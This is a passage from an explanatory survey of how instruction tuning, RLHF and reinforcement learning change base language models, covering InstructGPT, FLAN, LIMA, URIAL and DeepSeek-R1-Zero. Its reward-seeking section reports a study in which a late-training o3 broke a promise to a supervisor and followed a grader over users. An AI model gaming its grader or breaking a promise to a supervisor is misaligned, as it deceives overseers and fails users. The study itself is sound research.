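Reinforcement learning therefore reweights the replies that the supervised model could already produce. If one reply scores 0.1 higher than another, a β of 0.02 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 148. A β of 2 multiplies it by only 1.05, so the rewards hardly matter. Real training stops well short of this solution, but the formula helps explain why people rated the replies poorly when β was 0 or 2, and best when it was around 0.01 to 0.02.

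The γ term is the ordinary pretraining objective. While the model learns from rewards, it also continues to predict text from GPT-3's original training data, which helps it keep abilities that the customers' prompts rarely require.

All this took far less computing than pretraining. The reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), gives this as a reason to think the process mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

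After all three training stages, InstructGPT answered the serendipity prompt by restating the definition and then giving an example about Lori, who moves to a new city and stumbles on the perfect job. This answer did the task, though less neatly than the labeler's. InstructGPT may have trained on this prompt, which comes from OpenAI's own data, so the example is more useful as an illustration than as a test.

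### What the labelers preferred

For the main test, Ouyang and colleagues used prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. Labelers preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. By this measure, finetuning improved the replies more than making the model over 100 times larger did.

GPT-3 is easy to outperform when it lacks a suitable prompt, so the researchers also compared InstructGPT with a well-prompted GPT-3. Two of them each spent an hour looking for a set of examples to put before every request, and they used the set that scored higher on the reward model. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to the prompted version 71% of the time. The supervised model scored between prompted GPT-3 and InstructGPT, so both the demonstrations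 and the rankings contributed to the improvement.

The single prompt used for every kind of request took two hours of work, and an expert who wrote a new prompt for each task would probably narrow the gap further. But customers had done something like this when they wrote prompts for GPT-3 itself, and labelers still preferred InstructGPT on those prompts by a similar margin.

The finetuned model also followed kinds of instructions that were rare in its training data. At least 96% of that data was in English, but when a French prompt asked for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote one in French. GPT-3 responded with three more story prompts. InstructGPT was less reliable in Swedish and answered a similar request mostly in English. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave an explanation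 that was not quite correct. GPT-3 answered that question about half the time, so the single printed output makes it look worse than it was.

### FLAN: instructions made from existing datasets

A few months earlier, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) at Google had finetuned a model without collecting new demonstrations or rankings. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, they rewrote 62 existing research datasets as instructions, composing ten templates for each. For example, a labelled film review could become a question about whether the review is positive, or a request to write a positive review. They then finetuned a base model with 137 billion weights on the combined datasets and called the result FLAN.

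"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" tested whether FLAN had learned to follow instructions in general by sorting the datasets into 12 types of task and leaving one type out of training at a time. For example, the version tested on judging whether one sentence follows from another had never trained on any dataset of that kind. FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets from task types it had not seen, with no examples in either model's prompt. On 10 of them, it also beat GPT-3 when GPT-3 was given examples. These counts use the prompt template that worked best on a separate set of questions, which gives FLAN a small advantage.

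FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks that consist of finishing a sentence or paragraph. This is what we would expect from the objective mismatch, since base models are already trained to continue text. Finetuning also made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at unseen tasks. Wei and colleagues suspect that small models used up their capacity on the training tasks.

Ouyang and colleagues finetuned GPT-3 on about a million of FLAN's examples, but labelers preferred InstructGPT to this version 78% of the time. The FLAN version did about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt, and worse than the model trained only on the 13,000 demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues think it did worse because research datasets favour tasks that a computer can mark. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming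 made up about 57%.

The comparison favours InstructGPT because its training prompts came from the same source as the test prompts, so it does not show that InstructGPT would win on the tasks FLAN was built for. It does show that how well a finetuned model follows an instruction depends on which instructions it trained on, so "following instructions" is not a single skill that a model either has or lacks.

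### Truth and toxicity

For some tasks, such as summarising an article, the answer should contain only information from the prompt. InstructGPT added information that wasn't in the prompt 21% of the time on these tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The researchers also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They first reported that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but the later conference version says only "more often". The size of the improvement depends heavily on the prompt. When the prompt contained six sample questions with answers, 69% of InstructGPT's answers were true and informative, compared with 25% of GPT-3's. When it also contained an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the figures were 32% and 24%. When people judged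 the answers, the InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Labelers had preferred this InstructGPT's replies to those of the largest GPT-3, so the replies people preferred did not always come from a more truthful model.

In the toxicity test, the models completed sentences, some with offensive beginnings. The table shows the average toxicity of the largest models' completions, scored from 0 to 1 by software.

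| Instruction before the sentence | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3 when given no instruction. It was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, and much more toxic when told to be abusive. Finetuning had made it better at following instructions, including harmful ones. It did no better than GPT-3 in tests of social bias.

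InstructGPT also gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. During training, the labelers had put helpfulness to the user above truth and harmlessness, but OpenAI reversed that order for the final evaluation.

### What finetuning cost

Finetuning lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". In SQuAD and DROP, the model answers questions about a passage, and the DROP questions often require some arithmetic. In HellaSwag, it chooses the most plausible continuation of a text. Translation is measured in BLEU, and higher scores are better in every row. All the models have 175 billion weights.

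| Test | GPT-3 | Trained on rewards, no pretraining text | InstructGPT | GPT-3 with examples | InstructGPT with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 69.8 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 35.3 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 39.9 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 79.1 | 82.0 |

Mixing in pretraining text reversed much of the drop in scores on SQuAD and translation. In tests on the smallest model, even raising β to 100 times its usual value did not restore the scores.

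The last two columns suggest that part of the remaining loss was not a loss of ability. Without examples, InstructGPT scored 12 points below GPT-3 on DROP, but with examples it was only 2 points behind, and on SQuAD the gap disappeared. Both tests score an answer by how many words it shares with a short reference answer, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences would lose points even when it is right. Examples would show it that a few words are enough. This explanation works less well for translation, where a 3-point gap remained.

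### Mistakes that remained

When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the false premise. It answered that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, then added that there was no hard scientific evidence. GPT-3's answer, which mentioned enlightenment and smelly feet, was stranger but hardly less accurate. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT makes this mistake because too few of its training prompts contained false premises.

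InstructGPT also sometimes hedged even when the answer was clear. Asked what happens when a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result, and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. GPT-3's answer to the same question included the claim that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. Ouyang and colleagues trace the hedging to their own instructions. They had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows, the labelers tended to favour cautious replies, and the reward model learned this preference.

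### Whose preferences the model learned

The pumpkin answer illustrates a general objection to the method. The reward formula is based on which of two replies a labeler picked, not on the truth or what the user needs, so the method trains a model to please a particular group of people.

Ouyang and colleagues write that the procedure aligns GPT-3 with the preferences of a specific group, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". OpenAI hired the labelers through the platforms Upwork and Scale AI, and selected them with a test of how well they recognised sensitive content and how closely their judgments matched the researchers'. Of the nineteen who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

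The researchers and OpenAI's customers also influenced the training. The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Customers supplied most of the prompts used in the second and third stages, and OpenAI had admitted many of them from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The labelers could not ask customers what their prompts were for, so they ranked replies by what they guessed each customer wanted.

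The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and for most comparisons OpenAI asked only one of them. Where opinion is divided, the reward model may therefore have learned one person's view.

To check whether InstructGPT had just learned its labelers' quirks, the researchers hired new labelers who had produced none of the training data. They preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The researchers also trained reward models on some labelers' preferences and tested them on the rest. The models predicted the preferences of the held-out labelers with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on. These results are good evidence that InstructGPT had not just learned the preferences of a few individuals, but weak evidence about anyone else's, because the new labelers came from the same two platforms and did the same paid job. The choice of labelers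 hardly matters for a question such as whether a sentence uses "serendipity" properly, but it matters more for political and moral questions, where Ouyang and colleagues accept that no model can match everyone's preferences at once.

Even a more representative group of labelers would judge replies by reading them, and Bender and colleagues warned that fluent text misleads readers. If it misleads labelers, they will sometimes prefer a reply that only looks right, and training will make such replies more common. The lower rate of made-up facts suggests that in 2022 the labelers caught more falsehoods than they let through, at least where they could check a reply against the prompt.

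### Models that learn what the grader wants

Newer models also learn from automatic graders, for instance by reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. A model trained this way may learn to do the task, or it may learn to satisfy the grader. It is hard to tell which it has learned, because its replies would be the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

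Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, took two copies of the same model and finetuned them on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that the grader rewards a certain feature, such as a particular way of writing loops in code, while the users or developers want the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and measured

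grader gap = (rate of the feature when the grader wants it) − (rate of the feature when the grader does not)

The gap would be negative if the model ignored the grader and followed the developers, and near zero if reading about a feature simply made the model favor it more, because both copies read about it equally often.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then finds that it cannot finish the task without it. In the accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), they report how often it broke the promise:

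| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any of the documents. Learning that the grader wanted honesty changed its behaviour. On coding style, too, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training, while gaps between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. In one transcript, the model returns 4 when a user asks for a random odd number and a stray block of data shows that a grader rewards even ones.

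Højmark and colleagues tested their method on three models they had trained to flatter either the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to flatter. The strength of the trend in o3 varied between tests, and nobody outside the research used these versions of o3, so the figures do not describe the one that customers had. The run also trained o3 for capabilities rather than for the approval of human labelers. It is evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to follow its grader, but not that InstructGPT had learned to do so.

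The experiment also bears on the Stochastic Parrots paper's claim that a language model's text draws on no model of the reader's state of mind. The late version of o3 used what it had read about a grader's wishes to decide what to do in a task that the documents had not set. It followed one specific reader's wishes over the user's request, which is difficult to describe as stitching words together haphazardly, though a defender of the 2021 claim could reply that it had only connected some word patterns with others.

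## LIMA, URIAL and three simple rules: how small a change is enough

OpenAI had suggested that the finetuning behind InstructGPT mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned that idea into a testable claim called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that a model learns almost all its knowledge and skills in pretraining, and that finetuning teaches it which kind of response to give. If so, a small amount of finetuning should be enough.

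People who experimented with base models had already suspected this. In the LessWrong post *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model*, rpglover64 (2023) asked how GPT-3 had acquired the ability to follow instructions. Jozdien replied that this was "not a new capability", because GPT-3 would already answer questions laid out with "Q:" and "A:". Jozdien added that GPT-3 soon began repeating itself and inventing further questions, which finetuning helped to fix.

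Getting a base model to answer at all may take much less training than getting it to answer well. Much of the disagreement about the hypothesis comes from using evidence about one to draw conclusions about the other.

### A thousand examples

LIMA is the 65-billion-weight version of Meta's base model LLaMA, finetuned on only 1,000 prompts with good replies. Zhou and colleagues took 400 of these from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a research collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts but replies in a consistent style, so they dropped Stack Exchange answers that were very short, very long or in the first person.

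Crowd workers then compared LIMA's replies to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They rated LIMA's reply at least as good in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Claude and 43% against GPT-4. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's reply in the other 57% of comparisons. LIMA also did better than the same base model finetuned on 52,000 examples.

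Zhou and colleagues found that adding more examples of the same kind didn't help, but adding a few of a new kind helped a great deal. When they finetuned a smaller LLaMA on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers, ChatGPT's ratings of its replies stayed flat. LIMA was first trained only on single replies, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in longer conversations. After the researchers added 30 sample conversations to the training data, it failed on one of 46. Thirty conversations seem too few to teach a model to converse from scratch, so this is good evidence that LLaMA had already learned most of that skill.

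LIMA's replies were less dependable than the comparisons suggest. It offered one user a link for ordering a pizza, but the link was only the word "Link" in brackets. When another user wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained the doses. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA is less robust than commercial products.

### Which tokens finetuning changes

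Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined the effect of finetuning token by token. They gave 1,000 prompts to Llama-2-7B-chat, a finetuned model from Meta, and generated its replies by always taking the most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the reply so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token.

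The base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Many of the tokens it ranked lower were words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "cannot". In an answer about dogs, the base model agreed with the chat model on the key word, "Chihuahua", and on most details of the breed's size. The two models differed most at the start of a reply. After an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could give the answer by itself.

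This comparison favors the base model, because at every position it continues text that the chat model wrote. Even at 77.7% agreement, a reply of 20 tokens would contain four or five that the base model would not have ranked first. If one of these comes at the beginning, the base model may write another question instead of an answer.

If the opening matters so much, a prompt might replace finetuning. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL that stays the same for every request. It describes a helpful and honest assistant, then gives three sample questions with replies. Each reply restates the question, lists several points and ends with a friendly summary. GPT-4 rated the resulting replies from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and clarity, and ChatGPT rated their safety. The table gives the averages.

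| Model | Base model, simple template | Base model with URIAL | Developer's finetuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With URIAL, two of the three base models scored higher than their finetuned versions. Finetuning seems to have done harm in one case. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly named Meta, while the finetuned version said the name had not changed. Lin and colleagues still thought coding, mathematics and work as an agent might need finetuning.

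Later tests were less favourable to prompting. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried URIAL on MT-Bench, which scores a model's answers to a question and a follow-up, each out of 10. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 6.13 with URIAL, and its finetuned version averaged 8.00. OpenAI gave the researchers access to the base model of GPT-4, which averaged 6.50 with URIAL, compared with 8.99 for the finetuned GPT-4.

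Much of the gap came from the follow-up questions. On the first question, GPT-4's base model scored 7.96, a point below the finetuned model, but on the follow-up it scored only 5.04. URIAL contains no example of a follow-up. When Zhao and colleagues rewrote its examples as two-part conversations, Llama-3.1-8B's average rose to 6.87, so a better prompt closed only part of the gap. Adding examples beyond the first 10 to 30 helped little.

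The same study found that a base model could do fairly well with no examples. It used the settings of Lin and colleagues, who always took the most probable token and lowered the scores of tokens already used. With these settings and no URIAL prompt, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.52 on the first question. URIAL raised this to 6.99, and the finetuned version got 8.06. So some of URIAL's apparent success came from these settings.

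### Answers that only look right

Ratings from people or other models are a weak test of a model's factual accuracy and abilities. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on ChatGPT's replies to a wide range of users. Crowd workers judged about 70% of the best model's replies to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and coding, the finetuned models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse.

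One of their examples is a question comparing two machine-learning algorithms. Both ChatGPT and its imitator began with an overview, listed differences and ended with a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the imitator's was wrong throughout. A crowd worker without training in the subject would be unlikely to notice the errors.

This supports part of the hypothesis, since the imitators easily learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge, which a small base model lacked. It also weakens the evidence from LIMA, because a model can win such comparisons without being accurate. Narrow finetuning did raise accuracy, however. Training on about 6,000 factual questions with ChatGPT's answers brought the imitators close to ChatGPT on questions of that kind.

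Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, show how misleading the ratings can be. They finetuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection. On new problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. They then had GPT-4o judge the same answers, using the instructions from the LIMA study. It preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24%. On factual questions that take several steps, however, GPT-4o did favour the more accurate model.

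Raghavendra and colleagues also tracked what improved as they added examples. After 100, the models had mostly stopped making mistakes in the format of their answers. Their mistakes in reasoning continued to fall up to the full set of 7,500 problems. Accuracy followed a power law:

accuracy = a × D^(1/b)

Here D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the task. If b were 5, each doubling of the data would multiply accuracy by 2^(1/5), or about 1.15. This continued improvement contradicts the idea that a handful of examples gets everything out of a base model. The later examples may have taught the model new skills, or they may have helped it more reliably apply what it had learned in pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both explanations.

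In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate style from skill by restricting which weights could change. They trained only the last layer of Llama-2-7B, which turns the network's internal state into a score for each possible token, to imitate the chat version. The earlier layers, which combine information from across the text, stayed as pretraining had left them.

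| Test | Base model | New last layer only | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 34% | 66% | 68% |

The new last layer produced nearly all of the chat version's improvement on TruthfulQA, but about half of it on mathematics. One problem was to find the total cost of three kinds of pastry sold by the dozen. The base model added the three prices without multiplying them by the number of dozens. With the new last layer, the model worked step by step and got all three costs right, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat version got the correct total, $694.

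### Measuring the size of the change

"Knowledge" and "superficial" are vague enough for both sides to claim much of this evidence. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length:

complexity of a task at score δ, given a model = length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least δ

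The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, so these methods can be compared. In these terms, the hypothesis is that a pretrained model makes many difficult tasks possible with a short program. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit.

For Olmo3-32B, a base model from 2025, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, less than a page of text) was enough to get 72.2% on GSM8K. A program of 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer ones did not do substantially better. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this result to answer Raghavendra and colleagues. A good score on a task can require little information and an excellent score a great deal more, so the fact that scores improve with more data doesn't refute the hypothesis as Vergara-Browne and colleagues define it.

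This measure counts the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it. Similarly, a safe's combination can be short but take years to discover, even though the contents were there all along. In practice, developers also care about the search, and they may need thousands of solved problems to find a change of only a few kilobytes.

Besides making short programs sufficient, the developers' finetuning also improved performance on GSM8K. The best program for SmolLM3's base model got 58.4%, while the finished model reached 82.8%. The developers had included GSM8K's training problems in the later training, which may explain part of the difference.

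Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made a much smaller change in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They used reinforcement learning to train a version of Qwen2.5 with 8 billion weights to score 91% on GSM8K, adjusting only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. Twenty-six bytes can't hold much of a method for solving word problems, so nearly all of it must have been in the model already. Finetuning on worked solutions needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same score.

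The share of tokens that training leaves unchanged is a poor measure of how much the answers improve, because a few tokens determine which way a solution goes. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) made the same kind of comparison as Lin and colleagues, using Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The probabilities barely changed at more than 83% of positions in one version and 98% in another. Yet replacing a small share of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices, as the base model wrote its solutions, recovered the gains from training. Putting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the trained model's solutions removed those gains.

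Finetuning can also raise a test score without improving the skill the test is meant to measure. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tests whether models keep track of where things are in a story, such as a key in a box. Instruction tuning raised the OLMo 2 models' scores on open-ended questions by up to 52.4 percentage points. It brought no improvement when the same skill was measured implicitly, and the smallest model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Testing the base models only with open-ended questions would therefore have underestimated how well they could follow the story.

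### Learning to answer without seeing a question

Many of the objections above concern the quality of the answers. Getting a base model to answer at all takes much less, as Hewitt, Liu and colleagues found in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024). They finetuned Llama-2-7B on the replies from LIMA's data, without the prompts. This training could teach the model what a good reply looks like, but not which reply belongs to which request.

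Hewitt and colleagues measured the result with AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges which of two replies to a request is better, with a correction for length. They compared each version with the same base model finetuned in the ordinary way, on LIMA's prompts and replies together. A score of 50% would mean the two were equally good. They also finetuned the model on single tasks, such as writing a poem to a given title. The table gives the share of comparisons won by each version of Llama-2-7B and of OLMo-7B, another base model.

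| Finetuning data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's replies without prompts | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

About a tenth of LIMA's replies begin by restating the request, which might have taught the model to link replies to requests. But rewriting those replies to remove the restatement made almost no difference to OLMo's score. A better explanation is that the base model could already match replies to requests. Given a request, the base Llama-2-7B assigned the right reply a higher probability than a reply to some other request 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the ordinary finetuned version. The base model fails to answer because it assigns a higher probability to something else, such as another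 request, than to either reply.

More surprisingly, finetuning a model on a single task usually made it respond to other requests too. A model finetuned only on poems explained in prose how American states got their names. One finetuned on mathematics also answered general questions, but often ended with four hash signs and a number, as the solutions in its training data did. The only exception was the model finetuned on chess, which answered almost everything with a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because nearly all chess games begin in one of a few ways.

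### Three rules written by hand

Because such different training data had a similar effect, Hewitt and colleagues guessed that the necessary change was simple. The 77.7% agreement that Lin and colleagues found does not establish this. A weak chess program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, and the remaining 5% could still be very hard to get right. So Hewitt and colleagues tried to write the change down themselves, without any training.

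Their program gives every token a score r, which is the sum of three rules:

1. The marker that ends the reply gets a score of 15 × (length so far) / 250.
2. Fifteen tokens get a fixed score at every position. For example, "I" gets −5, "We" gets −3, and line breaks, exclamation marks and the symbols for lists and headings get +1.
3. Any token already used in the reply gets −1.5.

The program turns these scores into probabilities and multiplies them by the base model's. This has the same effect as multiplying each of the base model's probabilities by e^r and then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

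p(token) = p_base(token) × e^r / Z

Z is the sum of all the products. Suppose somebody asks how to boil an egg, and the base model gives probability to only four ways to begin a reply. The base probabilities are invented.

| First token | Base model | Score r | e^r | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.50 | −5 | 0.0067 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| We | 0.30 | −3 | 0.050 | 0.015 | 0.05 |
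| Place | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.150 | 0.49 |
| # (starts a heading) | 0.05 | +1 | 2.718 | 0.136 | 0.45 |

Before the change, the most likely first word was "I", which base models often began with when they refused a request for no good reason. Afterwards it is "Place", as in "Place the egg in a pan". The rules make some bad openings unlikely but contain nothing about eggs, so the content of the answer comes from the base model's own probabilities.

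The first rule's effect grows as the reply gets longer. If the base model gives the end marker a probability of 0.1%, and the other rules change nothing, the first rule raises it to 0.3% after 20 tokens and to about 29% after 100. The reply therefore tends to stop before the model moves on to a new question. Together with the penalty for repetition, this deals with the two faults Jozdien had noticed in GPT-3.

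With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons with the finetuned version, up from 2.4%. Removing any one rule lowered this considerably, to 10.4% without the rule about endings, 14.3% without the penalty for repetition, and 16.3% without the 15 adjusted tokens.

The 24.4% is the share of comparisons the model won, not the share of requests it answered correctly. Its opponent, a small model finetuned on about a thousand examples, still won roughly three times out of four. The judge may also have rewarded replies for looking like answers, as GPT-4o did with the mathematics problems. Hewitt and colleagues print three replies and consider only one, an explanation of kickball, really good. When asked how American states got their names, the model wrote about the country's size and its first European settlers.

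The figure is strong evidence that the base model supplies the part of an answer that is relevant to the question. The rules are the same for every request, so they can't be what links a question about kickball to an answer about kickball. This doesn't settle whether the base model understood the question. The experiment also doesn't show that finetuning works by learning rules like these, or that three rules could replace finetuning for mathematics or long conversations.

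The result also depends on what was in Llama-2-7B's pretraining data. Hewitt and colleagues could not rule out that Meta had included prompts with replies, which would make it less surprising that such a small change is enough to get replies from the model. They used OLMo in the earlier experiments because its developers had not deliberately included such data, but they tested the rules only on Llama-2-7B. Base models differ in how large a change they need to answer well. In examples from *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026), Llama-3 base models often repeated themselves or echoed the prompt, while Qwen3 base models wrote orderly, detailed answers.

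## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Qwen: base models that already answer questions

Llama-2-7B, a base model from 2023, needed a long prompt, some finetuning or three handwritten rules to answer many requests. In 2025, researchers reported base models that answered questions without any of these. They also found that a base model could become very good at competition mathematics without finetuning on any sample replies.

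### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how they made it from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights. They went straight to reinforcement learning, without the demonstrations that InstructGPT's training had begun with.

Each question goes into a fixed template, which serves the same purpose as "Q:" and "A:". The template describes a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant reasons about it before answering, with one pair of tags around the reasoning and another around the answer. The question follows, labelled as the user's, and the text stops where the assistant's reply should begin.

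A program rewarded replies for a correct final answer, which it checked against a known solution or by running code on test cases. It gave equal weight to a second reward, for putting the reasoning inside the tags. The researchers avoided a learned reward model like InstructGPT's for these problems, because a model in training can learn to score well without doing the task.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training algorithm compared them with one another:

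advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct, and consider only the reward for correctness, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore depends on a base model that sometimes gets the answer right.

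At the start of the training that turned it into R1-Zero, DeepSeek-V3-Base already scored 15.6% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. By the end, after generating about 5.3 million answers, R1-Zero scored 77.9%, well above the average human competitor.

R1-Zero's solutions also grew longer, and it began to check its own work. In one transcript, it interrupts its solution to write "Wait, wait" and mentions an "aha moment". Guo and colleagues present this self-checking as a strategy that emerged during training. But in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 mathematics questions and found words such as "Aha" and "wait" in its answers before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero used these words more often, but the answers containing them were not necessarily more accurate.

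R1-Zero had faults that its rewards did not correct. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it was weak at writing and general questions. The researchers therefore reintroduced demonstrations to train the finished model, DeepSeek-R1. The table shows percentages at each stage. IFEval tests whether a reply obeys explicit instructions, and AlpacaEval is the comparison test that Hewitt and colleagues used.

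| Stage | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Base model finetuned on a few thousand demonstrations | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After finetuning on reasoning and other tasks | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Finished R1, after more reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero solved more than three quarters of the competition problems but followed the instructions in fewer than half of IFEval's prompts. The version trained on a few thousand demonstrations was much better at following instructions but much worse at mathematics. Doing what a user asks takes several abilities, and rewarding correct answers had improved only some of them.

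### Giving the base model more attempts

The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that R1-Zero learned new ways to solve problems, or that it more often used methods the base model already had. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these explanations in smaller models using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers to a problem is correct, averaged over all problems in a test.

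If a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a test has two problems. The chances in the first two rows are invented.

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| pass@1 | 6% | 45% |
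| pass@10 | 42% | 50% |
| pass@100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to somebody who wants one answer. But given 100 attempts, the base model solves problem B 87% of the time, and the trained model never solves it.

In a real test p is unknown, so researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. If one of four answers is correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

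Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on competition problems that they had kept out of its reinforcement learning:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
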